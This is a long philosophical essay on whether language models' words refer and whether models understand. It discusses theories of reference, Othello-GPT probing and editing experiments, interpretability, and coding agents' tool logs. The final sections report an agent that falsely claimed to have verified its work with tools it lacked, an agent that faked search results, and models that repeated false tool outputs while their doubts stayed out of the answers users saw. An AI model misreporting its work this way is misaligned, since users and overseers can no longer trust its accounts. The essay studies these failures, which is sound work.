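Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention to use a word with a particular meaning can be implicit. On their account, a speaker implicitly intends a meaning when the concept with that meaning leads her to say the word. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita has said something false, although her listeners can easily find a reading that makes it true. On their account, it is false because her concept of the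 animal led her to say "bat".

They give several reasons for thinking that nothing in a model plays the role of Sita's concept. Software splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and the tokens often don't match words or other units of meaning. The model gives "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word means the animal or the equipment. The same kind of network can learn to process proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that anything in the model registers that its vectors stand for language. They also think that if the model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens, since training rewards it for doing so.

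The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector the model starts with. Rhee (2026) points out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a model repeatedly updates its representation of a word using the words around it. "Paris" in a question about capitals gets a different representation from "Paris" in a sentence about Paris, Texas. A model could therefore have one internal state for bats in caves and another for bats in cricket, and one or the other could cause it to write "bat". That is at least somewhat like what happens in Sita.

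The argument from proteins seems to prove too much. The neurons that process speech receive electrical pulses that nothing marks as language, and similar neurons elsewhere in the brain process other things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a set of vectors allows infinitely many interpretations, but so does a pattern of neural activity. For people, they appeal to internal representations whose properties match those of the things represented. Whether a model has such representations depends on what training has produced inside it, which can't be determined from a general description of the training.

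Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is also hard to accept in simple cases. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal. They say that readers choose that meaning because it makes the answer relevant, and that in doing so readers pretend a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result "ersatz meaning".

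They say the same about "and". A model might always follow the logical rules for the word, such as inferring "A" from "A and B". But an AND gate, a circuit that gives a signal only when both its inputs do, has the same structure and doesn't mean anything. So they argue that following the rules gives "and" a meaning only if the sentences it joins already have one. If that is right, a model lacks even inferential semantics, however good its inferences are. The comparison is less convincing for a whole network of inferences than for a single word, because a gate only combines two signals, whereas a model connects "and" with "or", "not" and a vast number of sentences.

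The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a theory of reference that doesn't depend on intentions. On this theory, a system can refer to whatever was the dominant source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of the name in the training text, then on this theory a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory that allows each name only one source. But the chatbot presumably got the customer's name from the customer or the bank's records, so the relevant chain runs through its input that day and doesn't include the boxer.

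### Photocopies and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's text can have meaning even if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. This would be derived meaning, inherited from the people who wrote the training text. Similarly, a photocopied biography of Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no intentions. They call the view that models only pass on human culture, as libraries do, "bibliotechnism".

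One difficulty is that models produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach it through two much simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a collection of human writing and copies them out. They argue that each word keeps its meaning, but that if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing because the order is an accident. The other program takes an existing sentence and swaps the name in it for another, which might give "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has written that sentence before, but it seems meaningful (and false) because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

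Lederman and Mahowald think a language model resembles the program that swaps names, except that it preserves intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. They offer a rough test of whether a model is sensitive to this property: models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

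Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, but only because the copier preserves what an author meant. They argue that no author meant anything by a sentence that a model has just put together. That is true, but it may not matter, because the meaning of "Plato was born in 1564" depends on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. If the model inherits both from human writing, the sentence it produces has a meaning even though nobody meant anything by it.

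Names that nobody has used before are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to pick a real historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing their identity. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think this name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But the name can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". They call this the *novel reference problem*.

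Perhaps a model's words get their reference from its developers' intentions. The makers of a thermometer intend any number it shows to stand for a temperature, so it can show one that nobody has ever thought about, and a model's developers might have a similarly general intention about its words. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, this view would seem to imply that only the chatbot's new names refer, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd.

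The user might intend the name to stand for whoever fits the description, but according to the paper, it would refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the prompt. The paper considers readers the most promising source of reference, but a frog that evolves to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain poses a problem for that suggestion. Listeners could learn about the weather from the frog, but it still wouldn't be speaking English.

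The problem disappears if the model itself intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that *interpretationism* makes this possible. On this theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation predicts accurately in many different circumstances and is easy to use. If interpretationism is true, behaviour can be direct evidence of intentions, including the intention to use a name as other people do, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main objection fails.

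But Block's table of stored answers is awkward for interpretationists. Attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to the machine would predict what it types very well for the full hour. An interpretationist must either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about how it produces its answers, in which case behaviour would no longer be enough.

"Marion Starlight" is also weaker evidence of an intention than it seems. ChatGPT credited this person with a famous pamphlet in favour of the third estate, which sounds more like the work of the abbé Sieyès, who outlived Robespierre by four decades. Because the prompt told the model not to reveal its choice, nothing in the transcript shows that it chose anyone before it started writing. It may have described a plausible revolutionary and left readers to find someone who fits. Asking it afterwards wouldn't settle this, because it could infer "Robespierre"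 from its own description, as readers did.

Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this difficulty. A model draws a new picture with typed characters, names the parts and then uses the names to describe it. Anyone reading the transcript can check whether each name always goes with the same part. The picture, like the wording of a message, is available to both the model and the reader. Success would be fairly good evidence that the new names refer to parts of the picture, but it wouldn't help show that "Robespierre" refers to Robespierre.

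### What training selects for

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, requires more for understanding than words with the right history. She proposes that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help causally explain what it does. She thinks the statistics of which words occur near each other offer a simpler explanation of what models do. Because people use words meaningfully, these statistics closely match what the words mean, so a system sensitive only to them would still produce text that makes sense.

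Titus's main example comes from a well-known experiment on human judgement. Participants who read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination and social justice, tend to say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia found that three programs that represent words as vectors gave the same answer as people. Titus argues that the programs could do this without sharing a human idea of what feminists are like, because descriptions like Linda's are more likely to occur near the word "feminist".

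That explanation fits those early programs well. It is harder to assess for current models, because a model could become very good at predicting text by keeping track of what the text is about. Titus accepts that this could happen. She thinks good evidence for it would come from altering a model's internal states and seeing whether its behaviour changes as we would expect from their supposed meanings, and in 2023 she found no strong evidence of that kind. Her objection concerns understanding, so it doesn't affect Mandelkern and Linzen's claim that a model's words can refer.

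Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière also think that internal states matter, but they use history to explain what those states represent. According to Rhee's summary, *The Vector Grounding Problem* sets two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the *function* of carrying that information. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but trees don't have rings in order to record the rain. A fuel gauge's needle does have the function of showing how much fuel is left, because designers chose the mechanism for that purpose.

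Training a model to predict the next word favours whatever internal states help it predict text, which seems to give those states the function of tracking text. Feedback might change this. If people reward a model for true answers, training preserves the states that lead to true answers, and these may acquire the function of tracking the facts. Lederman and Mahowald read a 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper as saying that, for current models, reference depends almost entirely on this kind of training. They object that models trained without feedback also write text that seems meaningful. This objection isn't decisive, because Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the text only seems meaningful.

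Whether feedback selects for truth is an empirical question, and Titus gives some reason to doubt that it does. After feedback training, OpenAI's InstructGPT gave truthful answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, but nearly all of the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with noncommittal ones, such as "I have no comment". Also, raters can reward only what they *believe* to be true, so the states might instead acquire the function of producing answers that raters accept. InstructGPT dates from 2022, and developers now also use tasks that a program checks, which tie the reward more closely to correctness, at least in mathematics and programming.

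### Identical models with different pasts

If reference depends on history, two models with the same parameters could differ in whether their words refer to anything. Søgaard discusses two identical models with different histories. Suppose one model reaches its final parameters through human feedback and another reaches the same parameters, by chance, through text prediction alone. On the function-based view, "Paris" could refer to the city in one model's answers and to nothing in the other's, though no test could tell the two models apart.

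Externalists already accept that two people can be in the same internal state and still refer to different things with the same word. Suppose one model is trained on everything written on Earth before 1750, and another on matching texts from Twin Earth, where a different liquid is called "water". The models could have the same parameters, yet an externalist would say that "water" refers to a different liquid in each model's output.

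Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a more extreme case. A community speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else about its writing were the same, a model trained on it would plausibly learn the same parameters as one trained on English. They conclude that Lederman and Mahowald are wrong to claim that models are sensitive to intelligibility. But that doesn't follow, because changing what the strings in the training text mean doesn't make them less intelligible. The example does show that a model's parameters don't determine what its words refer to, as externalists would expect.

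In these cases both models refer to something. It is more troubling if one of them refers to nothing. Davidson imagined such a case, a copy of himself made by lightning, which philosophers call Swampman. The equivalent here would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody's use of the word "Paris" would have contributed to this model's output, so on the causal account its words would refer to nothing at first. It could presumably start to borrow names as soon as people typed them into it.

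Nobody is likely to come across such a model. If each of the 405 billion parameters takes up 16 bits, the probability of hitting that exact set by chance is

1 / 2<sup>6,480,000,000,000</sup>,

or about one in ten to the power of two trillion. (Other sets of numbers would work as well, but surely not enough of them to matter.) Ordinary copies don't raise the problem. When someone copies a model's file, the new parameters come from the old ones, so the copy inherits the original's history much as a photocopy does. A real model that works well therefore almost certainly has a history of training behind it, and the useful question for an observer is what that history contained.

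### Reference as a profile

If reference needs only a chain of earlier speakers, it doesn't matter how a model processes the name. Rhee thinks this account is too thin, because a chain that leads back to Paris doesn't explain how a speaker uses the right facts about Paris in a particular conversation. Rhee proposes understanding reference as a *referential profile*, an organised set of abilities to describe a thing, tell it apart from others, draw inferences about it and accept corrections. Someone with a good profile for "Paris" connects it with the Louvre and doesn't confuse it with Paris, Texas.

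People form such profiles partly through perception and memory. In Rhee's view, a model could have only a derivative kind, formed from the traces that human profiles leave in text. "Paris" occurs near "Seine" and "capital" because of what people have seen and done in the city, and training encodes many such patterns in the model's parameters. Rhee doesn't claim that models understand language as people do.

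Since a profile can be more or less complete, the proposal suggests that reference comes in degrees. Luke's use of "Peano" would be near the bottom of the scale, and a historian of mathematics's use would be near the top. This would suit language models, whose training text may contain one name a handful of times and another millions of times. But it fits badly with the point of Luke's story, which was that he refers to Peano just as an expert does, despite knowing almost nothing about him. It may be better to say that *understanding* a name comes in degrees.

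Part of Rhee's argument for profiles is that people can't inspect one another's mental images, so they judge what others refer to by how they use words. That is a good point about evidence, but it doesn't show that reference consists in having a profile. The two women in the Twin Earth story have the same profile for "water" but refer to different liquids. Rhee can allow for this because the proposal is meant to extend the causal account, not replace it. An interrogator can then test much of a model's profile by asking questions, but has to learn about the causal chain another way.

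### What a search of the training text can show

A causal chain can give a word its reference without anyone knowing about it. But anyone who judges that Luke, or a model, was talking about Peano relies on knowing where the name came from. Someone judging a model usually knows that developers trained it on human writing, which is more than Davidson's interrogator knew about the object in the other room. On the causal account, this makes it likely that "Peano" in a model's answer goes back to Peano. But the judge still can't tell from this which Muhammad an answer is about, or where a particular claim came from.

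For a few models, people can search the training text. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in this data that match part of a model's output word for word. A user who gets an answer about Peano can see which of its phrases also occur in the training documents, and open those documents to see who wrote them and in what context.

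If a search of the training text finds a long and unusual sentence from a model's output, the model may well have memorised it. A search can also help check whether a name is new. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that nobody in ChatGPT's training text had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", and suggested that researchers could check such claims using models trained on controlled collections of text. If the collection were fully searchable, a researcher could look up every occurrence of the name.

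However, a match doesn't show what caused the output. Suppose a model writes that Peano was born near Cuneo in 1858, and 500 training documents contain the same words. One of those documents affected the answer only if the model would have answered differently, or with less confidence, without it. Removing one would probably change nothing, because the other 499 would remain, but removing all of them might. Researchers could test this directly by retraining the model without the documents, but that is extremely expensive for a large model, and the cheaper methods only estimate the effect. The model might also have learned the fact from documents that put it in other words, or in Italian, and a search for exact matches would miss those.

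Finding the document responsible would not be enough to show whom "Peano" refers to, because that depends on how the document's author came to use the name. The author might be a novelist who gave it to a character, or another language model, in which case the judge would have to ask the same question about that model. For most purposes, though, the judge doesn't need to find the exact route. If the name in nearly all the documents that mention Peano comes, directly or indirectly, from people who knew him, the judge can be confident of where the chain begins without knowing which documents it passed through. The route matters much more for a name like "Muhammad", because a great many people share it.

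Many developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't do this kind of search for most widely used models. Even a complete search covers only what the model learned in training. If a model writes that it is snowing in Oslo, its training text may explain why "Oslo" refers to Oslo, but a document from last year can't show whether today's snow influenced the sentence.

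## Othello-GPT and what looking inside a model adds

Titus asked for evidence from altering a model's internal states. This is hard to get with ordinary conversation, because nobody can list everything that a good answer about Paris depends on. A board game is much simpler, since the position and the rules determine which moves are legal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the game of Othello.

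Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, and a disc can change colour many times in a game. Working out who holds a square from a list of moves therefore requires tracking later captures as well as finding the move that filled it.

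Othello-GPT has the same basic design as a language model, but its vocabulary has only 60 "words", one for each square that is empty at the start. "C5" is an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input shows that C5 is next to D5. Nobody gave the network the rules or showed it a board. Li and colleagues trained two versions, both to predict the next move. One learned from championship games, using four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000, and the other from 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random.

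On games they hadn't seen, the version trained on random games suggested an illegal move 0.01% of the time, and the one trained on championship games did so 5.17% of the time. An untrained network did so 93.29% of the time.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the network had simply memorised games. Othello has four possible opening moves, so they removed every game that began with one of them and trained the network again. The retrained network still suggested illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it couldn't have memorised. The network has about 25 million parameters, little more than one for each 60-move game in its training set, which is too few to store them all. This evidence counts against anything like Block's table of stored answers, but the network might still have relied on shortcuts that don't involve tracking the board.

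### Reading the board from the activations

As Othello-GPT processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers, or stages of calculation, produces a new set of 512 numbers called activations. To find out whether the activations contained the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained a *probe* for each square. A probe is a small classifier, which in this case takes the activations and predicts whether the square is black, white or empty. They could check the predictions because a simple program can work out the true board from the moves.

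Some of the probes were linear, meaning they could only take a weighted sum of the activations. Others were non-linear and were themselves small networks. The table gives each probe's error rate at the layer where it did best. For comparison, calling every square empty would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
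| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is the control. Even random calculations preserve some information about past moves, so a powerful probe might be able to compute part of the board from them. The non-linear probe did far better on the trained networks, so training must have added something. But van Duijn and colleagues caution that the probe, rather than the network, may still have computed the board. Perhaps training only arranged the information about past moves in a way that made this easier.

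A linear probe can do very little computing, so success with one would remove most of this worry. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained one to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Its accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75% for black and white. In hindsight the new labels suit the game, because the rules are the same for both players and a network that codes discs as "mine" and "yours" can use the same calculation on every turn.

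Li and colleagues' choice of categories had led them to conclude mistakenly that the network's representation was non-linear "in an essential way". Nanda and colleagues treat this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A probe may fail because researchers chose the wrong labels, or succeed with labels that only roughly match whatever the network uses.

The activations could also have contained several copies of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes an experiment that tested this by removing the part of the activations that a linear probe relied on. The original probe had been right 99.4% of the time, but a new one trained on what remained was right 33% of the time, no better than picking one of the three labels at random. So the network seems to have only one linear representation of the board.

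Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried a different method because probes can pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello moves. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, though the error rate rose to between 3% and 6% when predicting two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear mapping to align one model's activations with another's. After alignment, similarity scores for different pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%.

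One paper presents the similarity between models' activations as stronger evidence of an internal board than earlier studies provided, which seems doubtful. Two models can have similar activations because they have learned something in common that isn't a board. The models in the comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and after that much training on random games, 27% to 38% of their suggested moves were still illegal.

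### Changing the board

A probe can find information in a network's activations whether or not that information affects what the network does. Similarly, someone might be able to read a chess player's pulse from a video of her wrist, even though she doesn't use her pulse to choose a move.

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used the board that the probe had read from its activations. They gave the network a list of moves and, without changing the list, adjusted the activations until the probe showed a different colour for one disc. Changing a disc's colour can change which moves are legal. Suppose a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing in the row to trap. If the network was using this board, it should predict the moves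 that would be legal after the edit.

They tried this on 1,000 positions. If the edited board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Scored against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each wrong move counts as two errors, because it is illegal and also displaces a legal move, so with the edit the network made about one wrong choice in every 17 positions.

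In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game can reach. The network then averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No game in the training data could have reached these boards, so the network can't have been repeating moves that followed them in training.

Li and colleagues had to repeat each edit at several layers because the next layer tended to restore the original disc, presumably because the network was still calculating the board from the unchanged list of moves. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding a fixed set of numbers for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc, and the network then predicted moves as if the square were empty.

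These edits are better evidence of a board representation than the probes or the correct moves. A network could produce correct moves from stored games, shortcuts or a representation of the board. But if it relied on stored games, changing one disc in the probe's reading would be very unlikely to change its predictions in just the way the rules of Othello require. The researchers changed the network's internal state instead of its input, so the edits aren't behavioural evidence in the sense used so far.

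### A board or a collection of rules

A person following a game can update the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, since a game may last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It seems to combine many small rules instead. One of its neurons responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It makes the network more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers correct. The network clearly relies on many local rules, though nobody has ruled out that it also contains a more compact method.

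Another complication, which Nanda and colleagues found, is that from about the middle of the game the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal, so the network may be able to use simpler rules about which squares are empty and what surrounds them. But editing the board still changed the network's predictions in these late positions, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

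If all these rules feed into a single board state that the network then uses, it doesn't matter much that they are untidy. It matters more whether the network can use the board for anything except predicting legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training networks further on small, artificial tasks. For each task they labelled every board position 0 or 1 at random, trained the network on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other lists of moves. They measured two things:

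respecting the board = P(same label given same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same label given different boards).

A network that generalises from the board should score well on both respecting the board and distinguishing boards. One that labels everything 1 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello networks generalised more from the set of legal next moves than from the board. They found something similar with a network that predicted planetary orbits very accurately. When they trained it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data they used.

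The results of the two kinds of experiment are compatible. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, and the results from Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks don't readily use that representation for a new purpose. This is a limitation, because people who understand a position can usually answer unfamiliar questions about it. However, further training changes a network, so its performance afterwards is only indirect evidence of what it could do before.

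### From Othello to language models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make probably the best case that findings like these amount to understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of one thing through a single internal representation, called a feature.
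- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features with one another to represent particular facts, and keeps track of changes. Othello-GPT's board would seem to belong here.
- *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact procedure that accounts for them.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. The feature became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and was most active only when the bridge was the subject. When researchers forced the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. They say that a feature represents something only if it has a causal role of this kind and the model uses it to do a task well.

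The bridge example satisfies the condition about causes better than the one about success, since a model that thinks it is a bridge isn't doing anything well. Othello-GPT is more convincing in this respect, because after an edit it predicts the *right* moves for the new board. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a single model can use sophisticated mechanisms for some tasks and memorised text or crude shortcuts for others. They recommend asking which mechanism does a given job, not whether language models in general understand. (Searle's objection to programs would still apply to all of these mechanisms.)

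More recently, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reported that some of Claude's internal activity works like a shared workspace, whose contents Claude can put into words and use in many tasks. For example, once the pattern for "France" is active in the workspace, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the workspace, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the workspace to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and control.

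If this is right, a model can converse fluently even when the part of it that supports flexible reasoning isn't working. Small talk, which took up most of Jones and Bergen's games, would then reveal very little about that part. But Anthropic was studying its own model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, while they were exchanging questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and the report was still changing. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an openly available model, which tests the method more than the claims about Claude. It adds that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

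Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. They want separate evidence for each capacity attributed to a model, though they don't say that every such impression is wrong. Othello-GPT is less likely to create this impression because it doesn't write sentences, but researchers' descriptions of it can still mislead. Nanda and colleagues, for instance, describe their edits as making the model "believe" in an altered board. The experiments support the plainer claim that the network computes something that matches the board and uses it to predict moves.

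Showing that a network has beliefs would take much more. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a probe trained to detect whether a model treats a statement as true may instead detect whether experts widely believe it. One such probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences with negations, though later probes have done better. Friedman and Duede also distinguish believing something from accepting it for some practical purpose, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. Both states can affect what a system says, so a probe may not tell them apart. They think researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch how the system behaves. If so, looking inside a model doesn't remove the need for behavioural evidence, and the same difficulty applies to any proposal to log a model's beliefs.

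### Which board the moves are about

Even a perfect internal board needn't be about any actual board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the link between the network and the game includes a convention that assigns each move symbol to a square. People supply that convention; it isn't in the lists of moves.

Rotating the board by half a turn changes A1 to H8 and C5 to F4. Every legal game becomes another legal game, because the four starting discs look the same after the rotation. A program that plays at random is equally likely to produce either game. The random games therefore don't determine which of two opposite corners "A1" stands for, and nothing in a network trained on them could either. This is a small, practical case of Putnam's permutation argument.

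The history of the moves might settle what "A1" stands for. The championship lists record games that people played, in which A1 was a particular corner. The random games were generated by a program and never played. Its authors took the names of the squares from Othello players, so the random games have a much weaker connection to real squares. On a causal account of reference, the championship network more plausibly refers to squares on boards, yet the network trained on random games has the more accurate internal board.

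Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning. In Søgaard's own terms, though, an internal board that matches the structure of the game provides only weak referential semantics. Strong referential semantics would need a connection to an actual board, and an observer would have to look for that connection in what happens when a person or machine places a disc on the square the network outputs.

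## Agents that use tools and the causes a conversation leaves out

A coding agent's output has effects without anyone's help, because the harness runs the commands that the model writes. When Othello-GPT outputs a move such as "C5", by contrast, a person has to play it on the board. Suppose a shop's website charges the wrong tax, and the owner asks an agent to fix the failing test. The agent's tool log has four entries.

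| Command | What the tool returned | Route it provides | What the entry omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the file tax.py | "RATE = 0.02" | From world to word | Whether the tool opened the current file or an old copy |
| Run the test | "Expected 120, got 102" | From world to word | Who decided that 120 is right |
| In tax.py, replace 0.02 with 0.20 | "1 line changed" | From word to action | Whether the new line reached the disk |
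| Run the test again | "Passed" | From world to word, after an action | Whether the test used the edited file |

Unlike Putnam's conversing machine, which had neither, this agent seems to have both entry rules and exit rules, at least for words such as "file" and "line". The first result would have been different if somebody had saved a different number in tax.py, and the third command changed the file if it succeeded.

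But those causal routes end at the computer. The file contains a number that a programmer labelled "RATE", and nothing in the log connects that number with the money that customers owe the government. The agent, like a chatbot, depends on text written by people who have paid tax to connect the word "tax" with the real thing.

The log also records the order of events but not which events influenced others. Typing 0.02 for 0.20 is an easy slip, so the agent might have guessed the correction and made the same edit whatever the test had returned. An examiner could check by restarting the agent from the same point, changing the test result to "Expected 105, got 102", and seeing whether it now writes 0.05.

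A sceptic can still point out that the model receives nothing but text. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that even a tool's failure reaches the model only as text added to its input. Searle would say this is the robot reply again, with the model as the man inside the robot.

A brain receives only nerve signals, so indirect contact with the world can't be the problem. But a programmer chose the English words in a tool's output, such as "1 line changed", whereas nobody composes the signals from an eye. An agent could respond sensibly to those words, as a chatbot would, without its behaviour depending on what caused them.

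The log can at least show that an agent's claim about what it did is false. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports, describes a case in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex claimed to have verified its work with a browser's developer tools. The user had never given it access to them, and the harness had no record of such a command. In another case, an agent produced what looked like web search results without running a search. Someone reading only the transcripts would not have been able to detect either fabrication.

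### A file, a report and a second route

A log records what a tool returned, which may differ from the state of the file. If we consider only the edit to tax.py, there are four conditions, because the file either changed or didn't, and the tool's report is either true or false. One agent's statements might depend only on the report. Another agent might track the file itself and be able to check it another way, such as by opening it with a different program.

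| File | Tool's report | Agent that tracks only the report | Agent that tracks the file and can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | True: "1 line changed" | Says the file has changed, correctly | Finds the new line and says the file has changed |
| Changed | False: "No change made" | Says the edit failed, wrongly, and may repeat it | Finds the new line and says the tool misreported |
| Unchanged | True: "No change made" | Says the edit failed, correctly | Finds the old line and tries another way |
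| Unchanged | False: "1 line changed" | Says the file has changed, wrongly | Finds the old line and says the edit failed |

When the tool's report is correct, both agents give the same verdict on the edit. If the report is wrong once in a hundred edits, the agent that tracks only the report will still be right 99% of the time. A week of ordinary work may not reveal which kind of agent it is, so an examiner needs to arrange false reports.

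Without a second way to check, neither agent could tell whether "1 line changed" is true, because the message looks the same either way, much as the two liquids looked the same to the women in the Twin Earth story. Getting this wrong doesn't show that an agent lacks understanding, any more than believing a competent liar shows that a person does. The second check must also be able to fail independently of the first, because it adds nothing if both programs read the same out-of-date copy.

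An agent can also be wrong about a file while still referring to it. Suppose a tool wrongly reports that a file has changed, and the agent repeats this. The agent's statement is false if it is about the file, but true if it means only that the tool returned a certain message. The first reading becomes more plausible if the agent withdraws its statement when the second route gives a different result, since it is then treating both messages as evidence about the same thing.

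If the agent can compare several routes that differ in everything except the file they lead to, the file is the best candidate for what it is tracking. This is a reason to doubt the sceptical reply that the agent is only tracking whether messages agree. Comparing routes in this way resembles Davidson's use of two observers to decide which link in a causal chain an utterance is about. Here the chain runs from the file through the disk, the tool and the harness to the text that the model receives. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, similarly attributes silent failures to the whole chain of agent, software wrapper, interface and tool, because the fault can't always be traced to the tool alone.

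*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines a checker that reads the state of a system without changing it. The checker can return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false", because some systems take a while to show a change that has already happened. In such a case, an agent that reported its uncertainty would be more accurate than one that answered "true" or "false".

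### What agents do with false reports

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from three kinds of tool: a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They altered only the part of each result that mattered to the answer. They also tested what each model could do without the tool. The table shows how often, on average, the models passed on a plausible false result.

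| Tool | All questions | Questions the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

More capable models did somewhat better. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the false result about half the time, and on 33% to 40% of the questions they could answer alone.

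Trusting a tool is often sensible, and most people would believe a calculator over their own mental arithmetic. Repeating an absurd result is harder to excuse, but when Yang and colleagues used absurd values, such as search results naming "11" as the German chancellor, the models still repeated them 12.6% of the time.

In the code test, the fault altered every number the program printed, so an agent could easily have exposed it by printing a number it already knew. In the search test, running more searches would have helped less, because the researchers rewrote those results too.

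The models' reasoning makes it doubtful that they were tracking only the report. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code runs where they then gave the false result, and they stated the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning to the user, so an observer who saw only the final answers would usually have missed the doubts.

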